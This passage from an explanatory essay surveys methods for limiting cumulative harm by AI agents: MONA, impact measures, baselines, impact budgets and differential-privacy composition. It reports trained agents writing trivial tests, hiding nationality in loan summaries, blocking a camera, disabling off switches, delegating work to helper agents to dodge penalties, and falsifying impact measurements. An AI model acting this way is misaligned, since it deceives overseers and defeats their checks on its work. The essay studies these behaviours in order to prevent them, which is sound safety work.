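In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they were far too easy. With ordinary training, it learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

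The second setting involved loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat that score by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality barely changed its decisions.

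The third was a small grid on which an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the DeepMind team's released data. By the end of training, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

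That agent had an ideal overseer, whose approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with a model that had to learn what to approve. With the best version, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, and the runs were very short, so they show little about how well a learned overseer could eventually work.

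The overseer also has to make the forecast without seeing what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan setting on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden signals returned, because a summary that nudged the copy towards the right answer received more approval. They accept that an agent trained on the overseer's foresight will not learn a brilliant strategy whose merit no overseer can see in advance.

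Each draw from the pump earns its own unit immediately and doesn't depend on any other draw, so the pump isn't a multi-step hack and the agent has no long plan for MONA to discourage. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent can still stumble into a harmful sequence if its early steps look good for other reasons. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning because such accidents should be rare. They may be rare for elaborate tricks, but in cumulative harm every step normally looks good by itself, and none of the three settings tests this case.

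Short-sighted training could even make the problem worse. It is equivalent to discounting with γ = 0, so a penalty that arrives one step late has no weight. Any concern for the wells has to come from the overseer's approval. An overseer who reads the gauge before each draw and approves less as the water falls is in effect charging a shadow price. MONA allows this because the overseer judges the draw from the present water level, not from its observed results.

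But Farquhar and colleagues also advise designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This is sensible protection against a single dangerous step, yet smaller steps are easier to approve. An overseer who looked only at the next tenth of a millimetre would approve all 5,000 draws, which the limit also allowed.

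## What each step is compared with

Limits and prices both need a number for each step's cost. A gauge supplies it at the farm, but an agent that tidies a house or edits a company's files could do damage in more ways than any designer could list. Researchers devised impact measures to get round this problem. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent has changed the world, whatever the change happens to be, and the designer subtracts it from the agent's reward. At each step the agent receives

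r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the world is in, s′ is the baseline (the state the designer compares it with), d is the distance between the two, and β (the Greek letter beta) is a weight.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the weight with two examples. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. But an agent shouldn't break a vase just to cross a room a few seconds faster. The weight is a constant penalty rate, so it has the same drawbacks as other constant rates. The distance and the baseline have different problems.

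### How far the world has moved

The simplest distance depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γⁿ if it needs n steps. The distance between the current state s and the baseline s′ is 1 − R(s; s′), which reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent can no longer return. An agent that has broken one vase can therefore break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty, which is a serious flaw when harm accumulates.

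Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead. It is the average loss of reachability over all possible states x:

d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains five vases, each whole or broken, which makes 32 possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them, and we ignore how long anything takes. After the first breakage, the agent can no longer reach the 16 states in which that vase is whole, so the distance is 16/32, or 0.5. The second breakage rules out another 8 states and the third another 4. Further damage now increases the distance, but the fifth vase adds only 1/32, a sixteenth of what the first added, even if all five are equally valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight than others.

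The other main distance is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't resemble anything people want. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for the null action,

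penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Paint spilled on a factory floor makes many goals harder to achieve. So an agent that stays able to pursue a range of random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers intended. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown without being penalized, because staying on improves its prospects for every goal.

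At the farm, the result depends on the goals. If one goal is to keep the neighbours' wells working, the first 4,999 draws leave the agent fully able to do that and the next makes it impossible, so the penalty is large exactly when the harm occurs. If the goals are random preferences about the water level, 500 mm has no special significance, and the penalty for draw 5,000 is about the same as for the draws before it. But a designer who knew enough to include the wells could have protected them directly, without a general measure of impact.

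As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, these methods also protect the agent's own options. Other people's losses count only if they affect what the agent could do. A distance measure may also ignore whether a change is good or bad. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

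### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. An agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, which is known as interference. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

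A second baseline, inaction since the start, is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to offset, which means undoing the effect of an earlier step with a later one. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent can cut its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

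The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent receives a penalty once, when it lifts the vase. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Harm also becomes part of the baseline this way. Suppose each draw lowers the water table by 0.1 mm, and a drought lowers it by another 0.05 mm in the same time. After 1,000 draws, the table has fallen 150 mm.

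| Baseline | Fall it assumes | Distance from the actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 mm | 150 mm |
| Inaction since the start | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| Stepwise | 149.9 mm | 0.1 mm |

After 4,999 draws, the distance in the last row would still be 0.1 mm. The agent has received a penalty for each earlier draw, but no later comparison includes those draws.

Whether the wells survive can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose there is no drought, the weight is 0.01 per millimetre, and the agent runs for 10,000 steps. Under the stepwise baseline, each draw earns 1 unit and incurs a penalty of 0.001, so the agent makes all 10,000 draws and the wells fail halfway through. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent is penalised for a draw again at every later step, because the water stays lower than it would have been. The total penalty for a draw with m steps to go is 0.001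 × m, so only about the last thousand draws are worth making. The water table falls by about 100 mm and the wells survive, although the agent oddly leaves all its pumping until the end. The baseline also resets if the agent begins a new run the next day.

### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes more than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the fall. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares two forecasts, one that begins with the agent's action and one that begins with the null action.

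Turner and colleagues show how much can depend on this. In their example, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it spends switched on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. If disabling the switch were compared with actually shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

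Rollouts give different forecasts for two ways of draining the aquifer. If the agent sets a timer that will run the pump 5,000 times, the forecast made before pumping starts includes the whole 500 mm fall in the water level. If the agent makes the same 5,000 draws itself, each forecast includes a fall of only 0.1 mm, because it is calculated as if the agent will stop after that draw.

Lindner and colleagues object to the same assumption for a different reason. If an agent that jumps is forecast to take no further actions, it can't prepare for its landing. They suggest forecasting with another policy, such as the one the agent actually follows. At the farm, that forecast would include all future draws.

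### Closing the door again

Some offsetting is good. An agent on its way to the shops has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Lindner and colleagues take this example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, which proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty.

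Krakovna gives a more alarming example, in which an agent must accelerate a car along a straight road to reach a reward at the far end. Once the car is moving, doing nothing lets it roll through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for this accident when it accelerates, whether or not the accident happens. At the light, the baseline is hitting the pedestrian, so braking may even add to the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the car never moved and the pedestrian is unhurt, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

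The designer therefore faces a trade-off. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, including the incentive to clean up. A baseline of inaction since the start restores that incentive, but the agent may then undo the good it was sent to do. Krakovna's solution is to keep the second baseline and change the reward, so that the agent receives some reward at every step the vase remains whole instead of a single reward for the rescue. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer can restart the baseline whenever the agent receives one.

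Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward big enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be big enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist shutdown. The researchers would rather use a causal model of the task to protect its consequences and leave the agent free to undo everything else, but they can describe this approach only for tasks with a definite goal.

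Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see merit in a compromise that compares the agent's plan for a short window of steps with doing nothing throughout that window. The agent would then close the door, but wouldn't try to reverse old changes that other people have since planned around. At the farm, a window of 100 draws would raise the distance from 0.1 mm to 10 mm, which exceeds the owner's 1 mm limit. Slower pumping could still pass, because each new window would begin from the lowered water level.

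### What the penalties add up to

The sum of an agent's stepwise penalties can understate or overstate its total impact. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the baseline already includes the crash. Krakovna later used the same road to show the opposite error. With rollouts, the agent is penalized at every bend for staying on the road, because each turn of the wheel prevents a crash that would otherwise have followed. Lindner and colleagues consider the design of a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an unsolved problem.

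The sum of the penalties can also miss an effect that something else continues. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that creates a second agent to continue its work. The first agent can then do nothing, so its behaviour matches the stepwise baseline and its penalty is zero, however much the second agent changes. Krakovna replied that this is a problem of delayed effects, that a rollout from the moment of creation would include the second agent's later actions, and that the designer can choose auxiliary goals those actions would affect. Armstrong answered that the first agent would be penalised only once, so creating a helper might still incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job.

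Krakovna's reply seems right about what a good forecast would contain, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would be large enough. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could get the same benefit by persuading a person to act for it. A direct measure of the world, such as the water level, avoids this difficulty if the baseline is inaction since the start, because it doesn't matter who did the pumping.

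Rohin Shah worked out the total penalty in a simple case, using a later version of attainable utility preservation that takes the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal and penalizes only gains in ability. In this case, every action has only one possible result, reward depends only on the state, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, and the agent never does anything worse than nothing. The penalty weight λ is constant. Let V(s) be the most reward the agent could still collect from state s. The baseline for each step is then the state before it, so the penalty is λ[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] for the first step, λ[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] for the second, and so on. Without discounting, the middle terms cancel, as they did for the levels of the discomfort machine, and the total is λ[V(sₙ) − V(s₀)].

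With discounting, they cancel only in part. V(s₁) enters the first penalty in full and comes off the second multiplied by γ, which leaves (1 − γ)V(s₁). The same happens to each later term, so over an endless run the agent pays

λ(1 − γ)[V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + γ²V(s₃) + …] − λV(s₀)

The agent can't affect the last term. The rest of the formula penalizes the agent at every step for being in a good state, in proportion to how good that state is. For example, suppose λ is 1, γ is 0.9, and V rises from 0 to 10, then to 20, and stays there. The penalties for the two increases are 10 and 0.9 × 10, which total 19, and the formula also gives 0.1 × (10 + 180) = 19.

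Shah concluded that such a penalty is less a measure of impact than an instruction to settle for less. It handles cumulative harm poorly because V describes the agent's own prospects. Under these assumptions, an agent could do any amount of damage without penalty if its prospects stayed the same.

*All's Well That Ends Well* uses the same kind of cancellation. As Naiff and Goel summarise it, the penalty for each step is γ times the distance from the baseline after the step, minus the distance before it. The total depends only on the agent's final impact, so closing the door cancels the agent's earlier penalty. At the farm, the total would reflect the whole fall in the water table, apart from discounting. But an agent that left the wells dry all summer and refilled them before the run ended would have a total penalty of zero. Even a correct total doesn't cap the impact, because each unit of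 impact is still penalised at the same constant weight. Turner's 2018 proposal also kept a running total.

### An agent that ties its own hands

Penalties based on ability create another odd incentive, which Armstrong illustrates with a robot on a grid. The robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button, but its auxiliary goal is to reach a red one, and it is penalized whenever a move changes how quickly it could do so. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and causes large changes in that time. A 46-step detour causes smaller changes but delays the reward.

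If the robot first blocks itself from moving south for several turns, it is penalized once for the restriction. Walking directly to the blue button then doesn't change how soon it could reach the red one, so it incurs no further penalty. The robot's plan never included going south, and it gives up the option only to reduce the penalty.

An agent that will give something up to restrict its own later choices is inconsistent over time, which leaves it open to money pumps like the one that cost Alex three dollars. Armstrong at first suspected that the constant resetting of the stepwise baseline caused this, but traced the problem to the penalty calculation, which uses the agent's best possible future actions. A distance that depends only on the state of the world, such as the fall in the water table, gives the agent no such incentive to restrict its later choices. But the designer then has to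 choose which features of the world to measure, which general impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Results from small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They scored each agent from 0 (the undesired behaviour) to 1 (the intended behaviour) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. They tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the best one, so the results are close to a best case. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

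| Test and undesired behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase: puts the rescued vase back | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box: pushes a box into a corner for good | 0 | High | High | High |

The stepwise baseline did well on all three, but each test involves one mistake that does all the damage. None of them involves drift.

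Turner and colleagues used five gridworld levels with runs of at most 20 steps. Their agents had 30 random auxiliary goals by default, though as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. The version without forecasts failed the off-switch level because of the delayed effect described above. When the weight was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing ended the run and prevented it from pursuing the auxiliary goals.

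In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife, a much larger simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Along the way, it could easily damage green patterns, which did not affect its reward. The researchers used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and compared the penalised agent with one trained the same way without the penalty.

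| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Removing | About 75% | Similar |
| Building, with more to damage | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

This is better evidence about cumulative harm than the gridworld results. Runs could last hundreds of steps and offered many chances to do damage. The penalty was stepwise, but the researchers measured the total damage at the end of each run by comparing the world with one that had evolved without the agent. The penalty reduced this total, by more than half in two tasks, but didn't keep it below any chosen limit.

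The method was also sensitive to its settings. In the easier building task, using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the reward from 30.9 to 0.2. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 more than halved the side effects but cut the reward to 12.1. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more damage than Turner and colleagues' method in two of the tasks, but led to less reward. In the task with random growth, agents trained with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing.

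### Language models as judges of impact

Agents that use software tools have far too many possible states for anyone to calculate reachability exactly. Some recent safeguards use a rougher test of whether a step is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes a widely used protocol that lets providers label a tool "destructive" or "read-only", though the labels are advisory. The guard and the labels both apply to one call at a time, and a provider would have little reason to label a tool destructive if each call drew a tenth of a millimetre of water.

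Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, stay closer to attainable utility preservation. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for the proposed action and its score for a cautious fallback action. The weight changes as the agent works:

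new weight = old weight + η(loss − α)

Here the loss measures the harm done by the latest step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer will accept a rate of harm α, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α if the fallback is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives.

They tested the method on text adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent earned as much reward at the 15% target as it did with no penalty, but about a quarter less at the 5% target. In a separate coding test, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger agent that was sometimes told to misbehave. The rate of bad work again stayed near the targets.

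The pump would be a hard case for this method because the weight falls after every harmless step. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, each harmless draw lowers it by 0.005. A weight that started at 1 would reach zero after 200 draws, so the agent would face no penalty at draw 5,000. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. When harm simply adds up, the problem is that α limits a rate, so the permitted total grows with the number of steps. At a target of 5%, an agent that takes 10,000 steps can commit 500 violations and still be on target.

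## Budgets for total impact

An impact budget caps the total impact of all the steps an agent takes over a stated period. Unlike a target rate of violations, it doesn't let an agent do more harm by running for longer. Suppose the farm's owner replaces the limit of 1 mm per draw with a budget of 499 mm. The agent keeps a running total, and before each draw it checks whether another 0.1 mm would take the total past 499 mm. It makes 4,990 draws, earns 4,990 units and stops. The neighbours' wells still work, and the farm has missed only nine harmless draws.

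This result doesn't depend on what the crops are worth, whereas the result under a constant price did. It also doesn't depend on the size of the steps, because one fall of 10 mm uses as much of the budget as a hundred falls of 0.1 mm.

### Unit, sum, period and size

To set a budget, a designer has to choose a unit of impact, a rule for adding up the impacts of separate actions, a time period and a cap.

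The farm's budget is in millimetres of water, which measure the cause of the harm, so the agent uses up the budget before any well fails. A budget measured in ruined wells would stay untouched until a well had already failed. But errors in the estimate for each draw also add up. If each draw lowers the water table by 0.101 mm instead of the estimated 0.1 mm, an error of only 1%, then 4,990 draws lower it by 504 mm and the wells fail.

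Falls in the water table can be added together, but some other harms can't. A traffic budget that assumed every car caused only as much delay as the first would let far too many onto the road at rush hour.

The right period for a budget depends on how quickly the damage heals. If rain returned 50 mm to the aquifer every year, the farm could use 50 mm a year indefinitely. If nothing refills the aquifer, a budget of 499 mm has to last forever. If the owner renews that budget every January, the wells fail on the tenth draw of the second year.

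A cap of 499 mm makes sense only because the owner knows that the wells fail at 500 mm. If they might fail anywhere between 400 and 1,000 mm, a cautious owner would set the cap below 400 mm, which might block thousands of harmless draws.

Some agent designs have a budget but don't cap total risk. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes a design that caps an agent's total spending on resources but checks risk one action at a time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, includes a "risk budget" that limits the probability that a single change breaks the rules. If that limit were 1%, an agent that made 100 independent changes, each at the limit, would have a 63% chance of breaking the rules at least once.

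### Turner's paperclip budget

Turner's 2018 paper *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed a budget that doesn't require measuring any particular harm. The design is an early version of attainable utility preservation, so it measures impact by how much a step changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. In theory, the range includes every goal that a computer program could score, with more weight on simpler goals.

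1. For each step in a plan, the agent makes two forecasts. In one it takes the step and then waits until the plan ends, and in the other it starts waiting just before the step. The penalty is the weighted sum, over all the goals, of the absolute difference between how well it could then achieve each goal.
2. The unit is the penalty for making one paperclip. The designer builds a device that makes a paperclip when the agent sends it a signal, and the agent keeps recalculating the penalty for sending that signal. It uses the smallest value above zero that it has ever found.
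3. The designer chooses a whole number N, which sets the budget at N units.
4. The agent gives each plan the score

   u − (sum of the penalties) / (N × unit)

   where u is how well the plan achieves the agent's own task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Doing nothing has no penalty and can't score below 0. A plan with a total impact of more than N units must score below 0, so the agent will never choose it. This limit comes from combining a constant penalty rate with a maximum reward. The reward R is at most 1 and the penalty rate λ is 1/(N × unit), so the limit of R/λ on total impact is N × unit.

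Turner illustrates the formula with an agent whose task is to paint a square of floor. N is 1, the unit is 0.5, and there are four equally weighted goals: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, and the agent is outside it. Knocking over a bucket of paint completes the task but makes the second goal impossible. The penalty of 1/4 becomes 1/2 when divided by the unit, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet through its one-way door would make two goals impossible without completing the task, for a score of −1. The agent knocks over the paint and then does nothing.

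The formula so far applies only to future plans. Suppose the agent expects pressing a button to bring a utility of 0.5, with a scaled penalty of 0.1 per press. It would never plan more than five presses. But if the button keeps failing, the agent makes a new plan after each press, and each new plan starts with no penalties, so it may keep pressing indefinitely. Turner therefore counts all past penalties against any plan that involves further action, but not against a plan to do nothing. After five failed presses, the past penalties total 0.5, so a sixth press would score below 0.

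This rule can also make the agent abandon useful work. Suppose a job has three stages, each worth 0.2 with a scaled penalty of 0.1. At the start, finishing the job scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the agent begins. After two stages, finishing still scores 0.3, but stopping scores 0.4 because the rule doesn't count past penalties against a plan to do nothing more. The agent therefore leaves the job unfinished, which can be worse than never starting if the job is, for example, a repair.

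Penalties are never negative, so no later step can reduce the total. But Turner divides time into epochs, which might last 100 years each, and clears the past penalties at the start of each one.

### Drift, delay and repair

An agent that uses its whole budget in every epoch never exceeds it, however much damage builds up over several epochs. Turner's agent has no reason to save up damage for the next epoch, because it considers only the current one. But damage can build up slowly without a plan, as it did when the farm's agent ruined the wells in the second January by continuing to pump. Longer epochs slow this buildup, but an agent that uses up its budget early has to stay idle for longer.

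Turner tries to catch delayed effects by measuring the agent's abilities immediately after each step and again at the end of the plan, then penalizing the larger change. The immediate measurement covers at least the next full epoch. An agent could still use impact shunting to delay an effect beyond the period that either measurement covers. Turner also acknowledges that the long-term measurement captures less and less as the end of the epoch approaches, which might give the agent a reason to save its most lasting changes until then.

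The ban on refunds removes the bad kind of offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, but it also denies credit for real repairs. If the farm's agent removes 10 mm of water and later returns it, an account with no refunds shows 20 mm of impact even though the water is back where it started. A full refund, however, ignores any harm done before the repair. A designer could compromise by letting repairs neither add to the total nor reduce it, or by granting refunds only after someone checks that the repair came in time.

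### Criticism and later use

One early critic doubted that an agent under Turner's budget could do anything useful. A rule that gave every action a penalty of 1.01 would stop the agent from doing anything, yet meet nearly every requirement on Turner's own list. The critic thought it would be hard for any impact measure to prevent every catastrophe, avoid relying on human values and still let the agent do useful work.

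Turner suggests starting with a small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible, but nobody knows in advance which new plans the next unit will allow. Turner also accepts that greedy people would be tempted to keep raising N. More basically, nobody can say how many paperclips' worth of impact it takes to ruin a well, so the designer has to trust that N units are harmless without being able to translate them into anything people care about.

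An agent could also falsify the measurement. In Turner's example, a device shows the agent whatever observations a goal rewards, so the agent's measured ability to achieve each goal never changes. Turner proposed a heavy penalty for any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to completing its own task, and expected this to block such tricks but didn't prove it.

Turner has since added a note to the post about a different problem. The post treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which Turner now considers a serious misconception. Turner thinks reward mostly controls how strongly each training example changes the system, so the trained system needn't be trying to get reward. If so, Turner's proofs about an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan may not apply to a system trained with this score as its reward. The problem is less serious for a budget enforced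 by separate software, because the software can refuse a step whatever the agent is trying to do.

Nayebi's more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps Turner's measure but drops the budget. It proposes a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, with five goals in strict order of priority. Waiting for human approval comes first and ordinary usefulness comes last, just below a penalty for changing what is attainable. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline, so it leaves out the harm from earlier steps.

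Nayebi also suggests two optional adjustments to the penalty, which would have opposite effects on slow harm. One ignores any change below a chosen margin, so a slow enough pump would never incur a penalty. The other rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed amount, so many small steps incur a larger total penalty than one large step.

Nayebi does keep one running total, a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the agent. Each action raises it by an amount the designer assigns, plus or minus some noise. The meter doesn't stop the agent and exists only for use in a proof. If the agent has broken none of the other safety rules, the chance that the meter passes a level x within T rounds is at most

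exp(−x²/2T)

For a level of 0.9, this bound is about 67% after one round and 99.6% after 100 rounds, so it offers almost no reassurance about a long run.

### Adding up small losses of privacy

Researchers have an exact unit and proven rules for adding up one kind of small harm, the loss of privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes statistics about its patients. Each figure may reveal almost nothing about any one patient, but thousands of figures together might reveal who has which disease. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each figure, so that changing one patient's record would barely change the probability of any published result.

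Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out the standard definitions. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the published result. The privacy loss from publishing a result a is

ln( P[M(x) = a] / P[M(x′) = a] )

The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

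P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Roughly, ε (epsilon) is a cap on the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small probability that the loss exceeds it. When ε is 0.01 and δ is 0, no result is more than about 1.01 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. The hospital can achieve this for a published count of patients by adding noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or 100 patients.

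Basic composition, the simplest rule for combining releases, adds their values of ε. If the hospital publishes 10,000 results at ε = 0.01 each, the bound on the total is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. A bound that high guarantees practically no protection, since e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

Advanced composition gives a much lower bound in exchange for a small probability of failure, δ̂. For k releases with the same ε, the total is at most

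ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂))

With δ̂ at one in a million, the first part is 0.01 × 0.01005 × 10,000, or about 1.0. The second is 0.01 × √(20,000 × 13.8), or about 5.3. The bound is therefore about 6.3 instead of 100.

The total is so much lower because the losses partly cancel. Some noisy results make it look slightly more likely that a given patient has the disease, and others slightly less likely. After k releases, the random part of the total grows with the square root of k, much as someone who takes random steps left and right usually ends up fairly near the starting point. But each release also reveals a little real information on average, and this part grows in proportion to k.

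| Releases at 0.01 each | Bound from plain adding | Bound from advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

Simple addition gives the better bound for about the first 28 releases. In the last row, the steady part contributes about 100 of the 153, so even here a slow drift eventually matters more than the random part.

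### When the next question depends on the last answer

Under these theorems, an analyst can choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but must fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Real analysts often don't work this way. Rogers and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking until a noisy answer passes some threshold, which could take any number of questions.

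Applying advanced composition after the analyst has finished, to the questions they actually asked, can understate the loss. The theorem relies on gains and losses mostly cancelling by a stopping point chosen without looking at the answers. An analyst who sees the answers before deciding whether to stop can wait for a moment when the gains and losses haven't cancelled, just as a gambler who can leave at any time can wait until they are ahead.

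Rogers and colleagues therefore define two tools. A privacy filter takes a budget set in advance and cuts off access before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss that is very likely to hold at every moment. Adding up the losses works for both. The sharper square-root saving works for filters, but Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases an odometer can't quite match it, because its bound has to hold wherever the analyst stops.

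Their filter had large constants that made it impractical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed this drawback. Under their filter, the analyst may continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε²

stays within the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squares of every ε so far, including that of the next release. For 10,000 releases at 0.01 this sum is 1, so a budget of about 5.8 covers them all, even if the analyst chose each ε along the way.

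The farm's agent avoided a squared penalty by cutting a step into pieces. An analyst who splits one answer into several also uses less of a sum-of-squares budget, but this is because they learn less. The average of ten answers at 0.01 each is about three times as noisy as a single answer at 0.1.

*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) confirms that simply adding up the ε values remains valid when the analyst chooses each one adaptively. More detailed measures of privacy need particular care. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that a natural filter for one such measure can fail after only two releases.

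### Why other harms are harder to add

Most harms lack the features that make these theorems possible. The hospital decides how much noise to add, so it knows the greatest possible loss from each release before publishing anything. A company whose agent deletes files or signs contracts can only estimate the damage.

Privacy loss also stays the same after publication. Rogers and colleagues cite a theorem that no further processing of a differentially private result can weaken its privacy guarantee. Other actions can become more harmful later, as when deleting a backup does no harm until the main disk fails.

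The theorems apply equally to the first release and the ten-thousandth, so the hospital can add up its losses without first finding a tipping point. The square-root saving depends on fresh random noise in every release. Draws from the pump don't cancel out, because each one lowers the water table, so the only safe rule is to add them up.

The theorems of differential privacy can guarantee that a total stays below 6.3, but people still have to decide whether a budget of 6.3 is acceptable. The method is also hard to apply to much of what AI agents handle. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding noise to free text is difficult because the text has many dimensions and its meaning depends heavily on exact wording.

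### Privacy budgets for AI agents

Some recent designs apply the theory directly. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses private data to write new prompts for itself. The designer caps the number of calls to the data in advance, and failed calls and retries count toward the cap. Once the agent reaches the cap, it uses a public default for any prompts it has not yet written. In one example, the agent writes four prompts with at most eight attempts each. Each attempt has an ε of 0.025, so the total for all 32 attempts is at most 0.8. These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

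A designer can also divide a budget unevenly. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives a larger share, and therefore less noise, to the private values that most influence other results.

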